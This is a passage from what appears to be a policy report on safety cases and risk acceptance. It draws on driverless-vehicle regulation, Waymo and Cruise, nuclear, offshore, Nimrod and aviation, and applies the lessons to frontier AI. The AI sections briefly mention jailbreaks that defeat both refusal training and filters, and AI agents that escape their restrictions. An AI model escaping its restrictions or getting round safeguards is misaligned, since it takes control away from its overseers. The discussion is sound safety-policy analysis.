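Under the UN rules, the system must be free of unreasonable risk and must perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The quoted words come from the draft, as cited by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, gives the same two tests for the adopted text. UN News shortened the comparison to a "competent human driver", but the word "careful" matters because average crash rates include crashes by drivers who are drunk, tired or reading their phones. A system could therefore crash less often than the average driver and still fall short of a careful one.

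The EU already had its own rule for fully automated vehicles, with a benchmark that is easier to meet. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines risk as unreasonable when the overall risk is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art.

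A footnote to the 2022 text also suggests an acceptable level of harm, which few AI rules do so openly. Its "indicative" criterion for putting these systems on the market is 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. The manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the result is free of unreasonable risk. At an average speed of 30 miles per hour, the criterion equals one death in 300 million miles. American roads had about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles in 2023, nearly four times that rate. Even so, a fleet of 10,000 taxis that each drove ten hours a day could meet the criterion and kill three or four people a year.

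The Alliance objects that nobody has defined the "competent and careful" driver precisely enough to measure a system against one. It also objects to the draft's requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", since no driver can promise that. It would prefer to rely on the absence of unreasonable risk until researchers have better measures. The complaint about measurement is fair, but the alternative doesn't help much, because "unreasonable" is at least as hard to measure as "careful".

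Draft guidance lets manufacturers choose their method. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says that a manufacturer should explain how it defines the careful driver and applies the comparison, but prefers no single approach. A manufacturer could, for instance, build a computer model of a good driver or specify what good driving looks like in each situation. The UN forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Until then, and to some extent afterwards, two companies could define the careful driver differently and both claim to have passed.

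Regulators can make parts of the standard precise. The EU regulation does so for the case in which another vehicle cuts in front of a driverless car. Let v be the speed at which the car is closing on the other vehicle, b the strongest braking the rule assumes, r the delay before braking starts and s the time the brakes take to reach full strength. The car has to avoid a collision if the time left before impact, at the moment of the cut-in, is at least

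v/(2b) + r + s/2.

The formula comes from the distance the car needs to avoid a collision. The car keeps closing at speed v during the delay r. Braking then builds up over s seconds, which adds about as much distance as another s/2 seconds of delay. Full braking takes a distance of v²/(2b), and dividing the total distance by v gives the required time. For ordinary driverless cars, the regulation sets b at 6 metres per second squared, r at 0.1 seconds and s at 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the threshold is 1.16 + 0.1 + 0.15, or 1.41 seconds. If the other vehicle cuts in with less time than that before impact, a collision doesn't count as a failure of this test.

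An inspector can check this on a track, but no regulator could write such a formula for everything that happens on a street. A Japanese official who co-chaired the group drafting the UN rules said the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

### Assembling the case

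A company that wants approval for a driverless taxi in one city first has to define the taxi's operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is designed to work. These might be mapped streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, by day or night, without snow. The definition limits what the company has to prove. If snow starts to fall, the taxi must recognise that it is leaving its domain and come to a safe stop. Showing that it can do this is much easier than showing that it can drive in snow.

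An auditor then examines the company's safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding, controlling and monitoring risk. According to Sidley, the system has to cover the whole life of the product and undergo periodic internal and external audits. An auditor might pick a problem that a test driver reported and check who assessed it, who approved the fix and whether the fix reached every car.

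The Alliance argues that rules about procedures don't guarantee any minimum level of safety, and it's right that a company with excellent paperwork can build a dangerous car. But an authority can't repeat years of testing, so it has to decide how far to trust the organisation that did the tests. An audit gives it some evidence of how trustworthy that organisation is.

In the safety case, the company describes the system, lists the hazards and argues that the residual risk is acceptable. Suppose one hazard is that the taxi hits a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars at night. Three industry standards each help the company deal with a different part of this problem.

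ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor cable that prevents a driverless taxi from detecting a pedestrian. Under the standard, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could still avoid the harm. The rating determines how rigorously they must design and test the parts involved. Because a driverless vehicle has no driver to take over, engineers can seldom claim that someone would avoid the harm.

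ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, the software might mistake a crouching pedestrian for a rubbish bag even though every sensor is working. Engineers following the standard look for conditions that trigger such mistakes, address those they find and keep searching for others. This is the more relevant standard for machine learning, because a neural network can give a wrong answer without any fault that could be repaired.

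UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a vehicle without a human driver. It lists subjects that the case must address, along with common mistakes, and requires an independent assessment. It sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles, so each company must decide for itself how safe is safe enough. Under UL 4600, companies also choose indicators that would reveal a false claim once the vehicles are in use. If a company assumes that its taxi brakes hard for pedestrians at most once in 10,000 miles, it should count how often the taxi does so.

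Most of the evidence for the taxi will come from simulation, because testers can't have pedestrians step in front of it thousands of times. The UN rules therefore require the manufacturer to show that its simulations are credible and to combine them with tests on tracks and public roads. For example, the company could run the same emergency stop in the simulator and on a wet track. If the simulated taxi stops in 18 metres and the real one needs 21, the simulations are poor evidence about wet streets, no matter how many the company has run.

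The Alliance supports using all three kinds of test but complains that the draft is too detailed, down to the qualifications of individual simulation staff. It also points out that the draft doesn't define how much validation is "sufficient". The second complaint is more serious, because it means the rules assign the burden of proof without setting a standard.

### Review, approval and monitoring

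The draft UN rules call for an independent review of the safety case, but the Alliance found that they didn't specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company, what qualifications the reviewer needs or who is liable if the reviewer approves a dangerous system. The authority, or an assessor it appoints, then examines the case and can run its own tests to confirm it.

The EU regulation describes a similar process. The approval authority carries out "targeted spot checks and tests" to check whether the safety argument is sound and whether the manufacturer follows the processes it has described. If the authority is satisfied, the residual risk counts as acceptable and the vehicle can enter service. The manufacturer is still responsible for the system's safety throughout the system's life.

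Authorities may not be able to assess safety cases in the depth the rules envisage. The Alliance claims that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to do so. It has an interest in saying this, since its members would rather certify themselves, but American meat inspectors and New Zealand's building certifiers had the same problem with simpler products. The rules also have gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the British delegation in September listed requirements with no matching instructions for assessors, and instructions with no matching requirement.

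After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles, record safety data on board and report serious events. The Alliance thinks the draft's reporting threshold of "medical attention" is too low, because it could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. Too many trivial reports could hide the important ones, but serious crashes are rare, so regulators also need to learn from near misses.

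In October, the European Commission presented research that tested possible warning signs of crashes on American driving records, which included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A company that sees its taxis following other cars too closely can act before anyone gets hurt.

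Software updates make approval harder to keep current. According to a paper summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, a retrained system is a new version, which the manufacturer must validate again. The Netherlands has proposed that authorities could instead audit how a company manages its AI, partly to avoid approving every model update. Japan has asked whether the rules need changes for "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding where to steer. Engineers can test such a model's driving, but they struggle to explain why it made a particular decision or to find the cause of a crash. This weakens any safety case that depends on showing how each component prevents a hazard.

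### Waymo's safety case and crash record

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published more about its method than its competitors have. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò et al., 2023) explains that the top claim in Waymo's safety case is the absence of unreasonable risk. It divides hazards into those from the vehicle's design, those from the way it drives and those from running a taxi service. A later Waymo paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), describes twelve acceptance criteria for releasing a new version of the software. The criteria include the software's predicted collision risk, its performance in collision-avoidance tests and its cybersecurity.

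Waymo hasn't published its full safety case or the thresholds it uses, so outsiders can judge whether the method is sensible but not whether a given release should have passed.

For its collision-avoidance tests, Waymo built a model of a human driver who is sober and always watching the road, which is one way to make the "competent and careful" driver measurable. Scanlon and colleagues (2022) tested the model and Waymo's software in simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, each in the position of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. This is modest evidence, because the sample was small and Waymo designed the model driver, but it rightly compares the software with a competent and careful driver instead of an average one.

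Crash records from real streets are stronger evidence. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study, covers Waymo's driving without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin through January 2025. The researchers counted crashes from the reports Waymo must file with NHTSA. They compared these with human drivers' crashes on similar roads in the same places, and adjusted for where Waymo's cars drive most.

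Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths than human drivers did. They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval, 87% to 99%). The study divided crashes into eleven types and found none in which Waymo did significantly worse than people.

A comparison of reported crashes could be skewed because companies must report even minor ones, while people often don't tell the police about theirs. The researchers corrected for this with a federal estimate that about 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. The correction doesn't explain the 96% reduction at intersections, which would still be about 94% if every human crash had been reported to the police.

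Insurance claims give a similar result. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles, where human drivers would have produced about 26. Using claims also avoids some of the problems with crash reports, because injured people have a reason to file a claim.

The crash study is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do on the same city streets. Waymo employees wrote it, but other researchers can check it against public crash reports. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the average American rate, human drivers would have had fewer than one fatal crash over the study's 56.7 million miles, so showing a lower death rate would take far more driving. The study also left out freeways, combined results from many versions of the software, and had no benchmark for a careful driver.

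A good crash rate can also hide a specific fault. In the autumn of 2025, the Austin school district counted 19 times that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Some happened after a software update meant to fix the problem. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles that December. The cars hadn't hit any children, so the fault didn't show up in injury statistics. It became known because people outside the company recorded what the cars were doing.

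### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi also hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The next day, Cruise staff met officials from NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The staff already knew about the dragging but didn't mention it. They meant to rely on a video to show it, but a poor internet connection interrupted the playback. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

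The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It didn't find that staff had set out to deceive. But Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and in November 2024 it admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business a month later.

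The crash showed that Cruise's hazard analysis had missed a case. Pulling over after a collision is sensible unless someone is under the car. The draft UN rules would require a vehicle to stay where it is after a collision until a road safety agent directs it to move. The Alliance objected that help may take a long time to arrive in parts of the United States, but blocking a lane is usually a smaller problem than moving a car with someone under it.

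Cruise's silence damaged its business more than the software fault did. Officials could have forgiven a rare failure that the company explained and fixed, but once they learned what Cruise had left out, they couldn't rely on anything else it had told them. A safety case is open to the same problem, because reviewers see mainly what the company chooses to include.

Severe penalties help deter concealment. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information. But honest companies also need to be able to write down their doubts. The Alliance fears that plaintiffs in American lawsuits would use internal safety analyses as admissions of guilt, and it wants the law to protect those analyses. Some protection seems reasonable, as long as it doesn't let companies hide facts from the regulator.

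### What carries over to frontier AI

A regulator could copy much of this process for AI. It could audit the developer's safety management, read a safety case, run spot checks and require reports after release. The demand for credible simulations is especially worth copying. Just as a carmaker has to show that its simulator matches results on the track, an AI developer should have to show that an evaluation score predicts what happens when people use the model. The regulator could also treat a retrained model as a new version, so that the developer couldn't rely on tests of a model it no longer sells.

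Driving, however, is a bounded task, so the EU regulation can list the situations a car may meet, such as a cyclist crossing or a vehicle cutting in, and what the car should do in each. Users may ask a frontier model for a poem, a tax return or a computer virus, so its developer would have to narrow the safety claim. "This model doesn't help novices to grow a dangerous virus" is specific enough to test, but the developer would then need separate safety cases for cyberattacks and loss of control.

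The operational design domain is harder to apply to AI models. A driverless taxi can detect snow, but a model has more trouble detecting forbidden requests because people who want forbidden help disguise what they ask for. Restricting access to vetted customers creates a boundary if the account checks work, but that boundary disappears once the developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then run the model and remove its safeguards.

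Comparisons with humans also work less well for frontier AI than for driverless vehicles. Driverless taxis do the same job on the same streets as taxis with human drivers. For help with weapons, the useful comparison is between people with the model and people without it, as in the virus trial, and the result can change whenever another company releases a model. Comparing a model with a careful human expert may still be useful for some behaviour, such as whether an AI agent deletes files without permission. But the developer also has to account for scale, because millions of copies of a model can make the same mistake on the same day.

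The biggest difference is how often harm occurs. Waymo can measure its safety because ordinary drivers injure people every few hundred thousand miles and a single crash rarely kills more than a few people. A company can start in one city, count the crashes and expand if the numbers are good. Nobody can responsibly establish the rate of AI-assisted pandemics that way. AI developers can count lesser events, such as successful jailbreaks or agents that escape their restrictions, and they should report them. But they can't check which of their warning signs matter against a record of past catastrophes, as the European Commission could when it tested its warning signs for cars against 1,402 recorded crashes.

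## Safety cases in offshore oil, nuclear power, defence and aviation

Reactor operators and oil companies have long had to argue about the risk of disasters that are too rare to estimate by counting past cases, as AI developers now do. In Britain, they make these arguments in safety cases, and most of the rules requiring safety cases followed a disaster. In *Safety Cases*, Kelly (2011) traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and two accidents in 1988, the Piper Alpha oil platform fire and the Clapham rail crash. Civil aircraft makers work under a different system.

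### Nuclear power

Britain's Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 set up a licensing system that requires a safety case at every phase of a plant's life, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which also covers the history of the method. The operator writes the case before construction, revises it as the plant changes and normally reviews all of it every ten years. The operator also takes the plant's operating limits from the case. If the case assumes that the coolant stays below a certain temperature, control room staff have to keep it there.

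Britain has not had a reactor accident as serious as Windscale since. The United States, with several times as many reactors and more prescriptive rules, has had one of similar severity, at Three Mile Island in 1979. One accident is too few to show which regulatory system is better.

American regulators wrote detailed rules for light water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant. From the 1970s they also used probabilistic risk assessment, a method of estimating how often a plant would have a serious accident. An analyst starts with an event that disturbs the plant and asks what happens if each safety system works or fails. The analyst estimates each system's chance of failure from the failure rates of its pumps, valves and operators, multiplies the probabilities along each sequence of failures to get the frequency of that accident, and adds up the sequences to get the total.

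Suppose a plant loses outside electricity once every ten years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both generators fail one time in 10,000, and the plant loses all power about once in 100,000 years. Now suppose a single cause, such as a flood, also disables both generators one time in 1,000. The plant then loses all power about once in 9,000 years, or 11 times as often. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami flooded nearly all the generators. An AI developer wrongly assumes that failures are independent if it multiplies the failure rates of refusal training and an output filter when one jailbreak can defeat both.

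The first large American study of this kind was published in 1975. Reviewers found three years later that the study had understated the uncertainty in its figures, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Engineers kept using the method because it is good at identifying which failures matter most, even when the estimate of total risk is doubtful.

The commission has now built a licensing route, Part 53, around such analysis. The rule took effect on 29 April 2026. The NRC (2026) says its earlier requirements mainly addressed light water reactors, and that the new ones are "performance-based" and cover other technologies. The two older routes remain open, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes Part 53 as less prescriptive than either. In exchange for more freedom in design, applicants must develop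 robust risk models and show that they meet the safety criteria, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026). The rule is too new to have a safety record.

### Offshore oil

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that another crew had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The resulting leak caused an explosion, and oil and gas fires then destroyed the platform. Neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the shared pipeline for a time, which fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 people, many of whom died from smoke in the accommodation block while they waited for rescue.

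A Scottish judge, Lord Cullen, led the public inquiry. Until then, much of offshore safety had been covered by prescriptive rules, which listed the measures a company had to take. A company that took them all had met its duty, even if the list left out the hazard that killed people. A listed measure can also be wrong for a particular platform. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) gives the example of firefighting water, which would have worked better if operators could have concentrated it where it mattered instead of following the regulation.

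Cullen wrote that in a safety case the operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities", and that the case should be part of a continuing dialogue with the regulator. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in 1992. They required each operator to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, show that it had reduced the risks to as low as reasonably practicable, and describe the management system that would keep them that low. The operator also had to show that people could survive in a refuge for long enough to escape. After a transition period, a platform could not operate until the Health and Safety Executive had accepted its case.

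Zotov reports that the North Sea's recurring major accidents have stopped since then. No British platform has had another disaster on that scale, but there have been close calls. In March 2012 a large gas leak forced the evacuation of the Elgin platform, and the gas happened not to ignite.

When disasters are rare, a period without one is also weak evidence that a reform worked. Suppose that, before the reform, a disaster like Piper Alpha happened every 30 years on average. Even if the reform did nothing, the chance of 30 years without another would be e^-1, or 37%. The chance of 90 years without another would still be 5%.

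Safety cases were only one of several changes. The government moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. Companies added emergency valves to pipelines and changed how they controlled maintenance work. Minor leaks are common enough to count, but the regulator's detailed records of them begin in 1992, so there is no comparable figure for earlier years.

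Railways adopted safety cases too, and Cullen heard evidence about them when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove crash of 1999, which killed 31 people. According to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), witnesses told him that operators hired consultants to write their cases and aimed to satisfy the regulations rather than improve safety. One former inspector said that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened in practice, and seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate. Cullen reported in 2001, the year work began on a safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft.

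### How the Nimrod safety case missed the fire

The Nimrod was a patrol aircraft based on the Comet, an early jet airliner. Its makers created the fatal hazard in three steps. Around 1969 they fitted a duct that carried very hot air between the engines. The duct sat in a bay next to a fuel tank. About ten years later they added a cooling system that kept the duct hot during flight. Around 1989 they fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the air, which could make a tank overflow through a relief valve. The escaped fuel could run back along the fuselage and seep into the bay with the hot duct.

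On 2 September 2006, the Nimrod aircraft XV230 took on fuel over Afghanistan, and fire warnings went off within 90 seconds (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*). The crew could not reach the fire, and six minutes later the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

The fuel most likely came from an overflow. If so, no part of the aircraft had broken, and the relief valve and the duct both worked as designed. Testing each part for faults would not have found the problem. Finding it required considering how the parts worked together, and the safety case was the best chance to do that.

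The Ministry of Defence began requiring safety cases for military aircraft in September 2002. BAE Systems, whose predecessors had built the Nimrod, prepared most of that aircraft's safety case. The Ministry team that managed the Nimrod finished it, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, spent two years investigating why the safety case failed and set out the sequence of events in *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009).

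The people involved in the Nimrod safety case assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the case as documenting what they already knew. But in-flight refuelling had been added later, the aircraft were getting older and the air force was using them more heavily, so the 30-year record was partly evidence of how safe the aircraft had been before these changes.

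BAE Systems listed the hazards but left 40% of them "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot duct, was one of these. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task, and did not disclose how much it had left open. QinetiQ's staff signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The Ministry team did not read them carefully. It assessed the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". In November 2004, the duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thinks this should have been a "wake up call", but nobody properly reconsidered the fire hazard.

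The Military Aviation Authority's manual goes through the errors in the case. Most were statements that someone could have checked by looking at an aircraft or its maintenance records:

| Statement in the safety case | What was true |
|---|---|
| A system for detecting and suppressing fires protects the bay. | The bay had neither. |
| The hot duct is in use only when the engines start. | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight. |
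| Insulation keeps the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside. | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts. |
| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours. | By 2006, operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight. |

The people who flew and repaired the Nimrod at RAF Kinloss could have corrected these statements, but they had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The complete version could be read on only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

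BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for its failings and apologised in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009). The government accepted almost all of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations and set up the Military Aviation Authority as a new regulator. Haddon-Cave wanted short "risk cases", which the armed forces would write themselves with the help of the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The new name was meant to make writers start from the risks. The MoD's *Tornado Safety Case* (2004), for another aircraft, had the top goal of showing that the aircraft's operations "are acceptably safe", which encourages the writer to look for supporting evidence. Engineers at the University of York recommended the wording "the risks are controlled", which directs attention to what the risks are.

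*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that the Ministry eventually rejected the idea of risk cases. The reforms did not fully solve the problem, and the new regulator later found that military safety cases were still too often collections of evidence with no argument connecting them.

AI developers could easily repeat the first step in this sequence. A company that has released several models without a catastrophe may assume the next one is safe, even though it can do more and its users will give it more access to their computers. The earlier releases are evidence about the new model only to the extent that its abilities, safeguards and uses match theirs.

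### Civil aircraft

Manufacturers of large civil aircraft have to meet numerical targets and follow prescribed procedures. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean less than about once in a billion flight hours. No single failure may cause such a disaster, however unlikely that failure is. Manufacturers can estimate failure rates for pumps and wires from experience, but not for new software, so for software they normally follow a standard called DO-178C, which requires more checking the worse the consequences of an error would be. For the most critical code, engineers must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out, and test whether each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

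These checks show that the engineers worked carefully, but nobody knows how to turn them into a failure rate. Regulators accept the checks because long experience suggests that software developed this way rarely causes crashes. AI developers have no such experience. They also could not follow the same procedures, because nobody writes requirements for the individual parameters of a neural network.

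In civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each argue for the safety of their own part. The Military Aviation Authority thinks this works because commercial flying takes place in a stable and well-understood setting, whereas the uses of a military aircraft vary so much that its operator needs a single safety case for the whole. A frontier model is more like the military aircraft, since a customer may connect it to a hospital's records one month and a company's bank account the next. Parts of British civil aviation do use safety cases. The Civil Aviation Authority's guidance *CAP 760* (2010) sets out a seven-step risk assessment that ends with a safety case.

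Airliners have an excellent safety record, but their certification has failed in a way that resembles the failure of the Nimrod's safety case. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within seconds, so they did not rate the hazard as catastrophic. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing had followed a detailed certification process, in which its own employees did much of the checking on the regulator's behalf, but this did not expose the bad assumption.

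### Leveson's criticism and the York defence

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic of safety cases, which she examined in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She mainly objects that people who set out to support a conclusion tend to notice the evidence for it and overlook the rest, which is known as confirmation bias. For example, an engineer who has to argue that a fuel system is safe will collect successful tests rather than look for places where fuel can meet heat, as they would if asked to find out how it could catch fire. Leveson also worries that regulators who read a long argument for safety will adopt the company's way of thinking instead of challenging it.

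*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) reports that she also objects to safety assurance that comes after the fact. If engineers write the case when the design is finished, they are under pressure to explain away any flaw they find, because fixing it is expensive by then. Moving a duct, for example, costs far more on a fleet of aircraft than on a drawing. This objection applies directly to AI companies that begin the case only after training a model.

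The best-known defenders are at the University of York, where Tim Kelly and John McDermid developed much of the theory in the 1990s. They agree that late safety cases are bad, but argue that safety cases can be written early. Kelly used the term "apologetic safety case" for one written to make excuses for a finished design, and listed it among the traps to avoid. Some projects do start early. *Turning Up the HEAT on Safety Case Construction* describes how engineers working on a new control system for the Merlin helicopter wrote a complete preliminary argument before the design was frozen, because later changes would have cost far more.

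In *Safety Cases*, another York paper, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the claim that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end, but call the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

Other ways of approving a system may be just as prone to confirmation bias. On an engineers' mailing list, Ladkin (2014) asked why the private engineers who approve aircraft designs for the American regulator "don't suffer from it in spades", meaning that they seemed to manage well enough. Another message on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reported that some companies submit the same arguments for the same equipment to civil aircraft certifiers and to regulators who require safety cases. Since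 the 737 MAX crashes, it is easier to believe that both groups have the problem.

Leveson is right about how the bias works, and the Nimrod is a good example. But her criticism applies more to companies writing and checking their own safety cases than to written arguments in general. The Nimrod safety case contained false statements about fire protection that a sceptical engineer would have exposed in one visit to the aircraft. If BAE Systems had supplied only test reports, a reviewer would have had more trouble finding the assumption that mattered. A written argument gives critics specific claims to challenge, but it does little good if nobody challenges them.

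### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Habli and colleagues have spent much of their careers on safety cases, but they call the evidence for the method's value "poor". The main review they found drew only on earlier literature and interviews in which people described their own work. They regard reports of large projects that succeeded with safety cases as "little more than detailed anecdotes". Critics of safety cases have no better data. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, which began in 1963 and relies on fixed requirements and strict audits, has never lost a submarine that it certified, but the Navy is a single organisation with unusual discipline and money.

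A controlled study of safety cases would be very hard to run because no company will build the same reactor with and without one. Most safety cases are confidential, so outsiders can't compare good ones with bad ones. Before-and-after comparisons are also difficult because regulators tend to introduce safety cases after a disaster, when companies are frightened and governments are changing many things at once. No such comparison is possible for the Nimrod fleet because the air force retired that version of the aircraft in 2010.

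The effect of safety cases may also depend on the country. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists, among published criticisms, that safety cases are worthless without the right regulatory culture. British operators deal with a regulator that can demand changes over many years of discussion. A government that required the same document without hiring people able to question it might get mostly paperwork, with little effect on safety.

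Habli and colleagues suggest asking more narrowly whether safety cases work better than another use of the same money, and by what mechanism. One theory is that writing the argument makes engineers understand their system better. A rival theory is that it takes their time away from fixing hazards. Researchers could test these theories by watching projects as they happen and recording, for example, how often work on the safety case led to a design change. If the benefit comes from engineers thinking harder, an AI developer that has a language model draft its safety case could lose most of it.

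Sujan et al. (2016) reviewed how six British industries use safety cases, and argue that hospitals might do best to use them to set out their risks, not to prove to a regulator that the risks are acceptable. An AI developer could follow this advice today, since listing the ways a model might cause harm doesn't require a reliable estimate of how likely each one is. Under a performance requirement, though, the developer would still have to show that the total risk was low enough.

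On balance, the record supports requiring safety cases for frontier AI, but not treating an accepted case as strong evidence of safety by itself. Haddon-Cave, who studied one of the worst examples in detail, still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. His opinion carries some weight, but it is an expert's judgement and not a measurement. A regulator that introduces safety cases for AI should therefore record near misses and successful jailbreaks before the requirement takes effect. Otherwise, in thirty years it will be no better able than the offshore regulator to tell whether the requirement helped.

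## Setting the acceptable risk and the testing it demands

Aircraft makers and nuclear operators argue that they meet a numerical risk limit that a regulator has set. Most AI developers have no such limit, so they or their regulator must choose an acceptance criterion before anyone can write the safety case. The criterion also determines how much testing the developer needs, and a strict limit on rare disasters can require more than anyone could carry out.

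### Absolute limits and comparisons

An absolute limit caps the probability of a stated harm. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, and as "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites these figures alongside American aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

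The aviation limit is strict but reasonable, because an airline fleet flies a great many hours and each aircraft has many systems that must meet it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a system that only just meets the limit has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

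A risk limit must also specify which hazards it covers and over what period. American regulators used to cap the risk from each of three hazards of a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast) at 30 in a million. They later replaced these caps with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, which is about the same total. If each category had its own limit and AI developers could choose the categories, a developer could split one hazard into ten and use the full allowance for each. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a period of 12 months might suit AI companies, but point out that a biological weapon could take several years to develop and would then fall outside the limit.

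Many regulators have settled on an acceptable risk of death of 1 in a million per year for any one person. They disagree widely about accidents that kill 1,000 people, for which the acceptable probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. This 100,000-fold range suggests that no calculation will produce the correct limit for AI.

Setting acceptable risk by comparison avoids choosing a number. French transport engineers use a principle called GAMAB, short for "globalement au moins aussi bon", under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing ones. The rules for driverless vehicles similarly compare them with a careful human driver. AI developers often look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found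 that companies use different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models.

The last two baselines are dangerous because they move. If each new model is 10% riskier than the one before, each release looks like a small step, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times what it was. If developers compare their models with each other's, all the models can become more dangerous without any failing its test. A fixed baseline, such as the world before a certain date, would prevent this, although it gets harder to estimate every year.

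Developers should also state the added risk in absolute terms. As Koessler and colleagues note, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Under the ALARP test, a company must keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The test comes from British workplace safety law, and regulators usually apply it between two absolute limits. The company may not proceed if the risk is above the upper limit, however much it would cost to reduce, and does not have to reduce the risk any further once it is below the lower limit.

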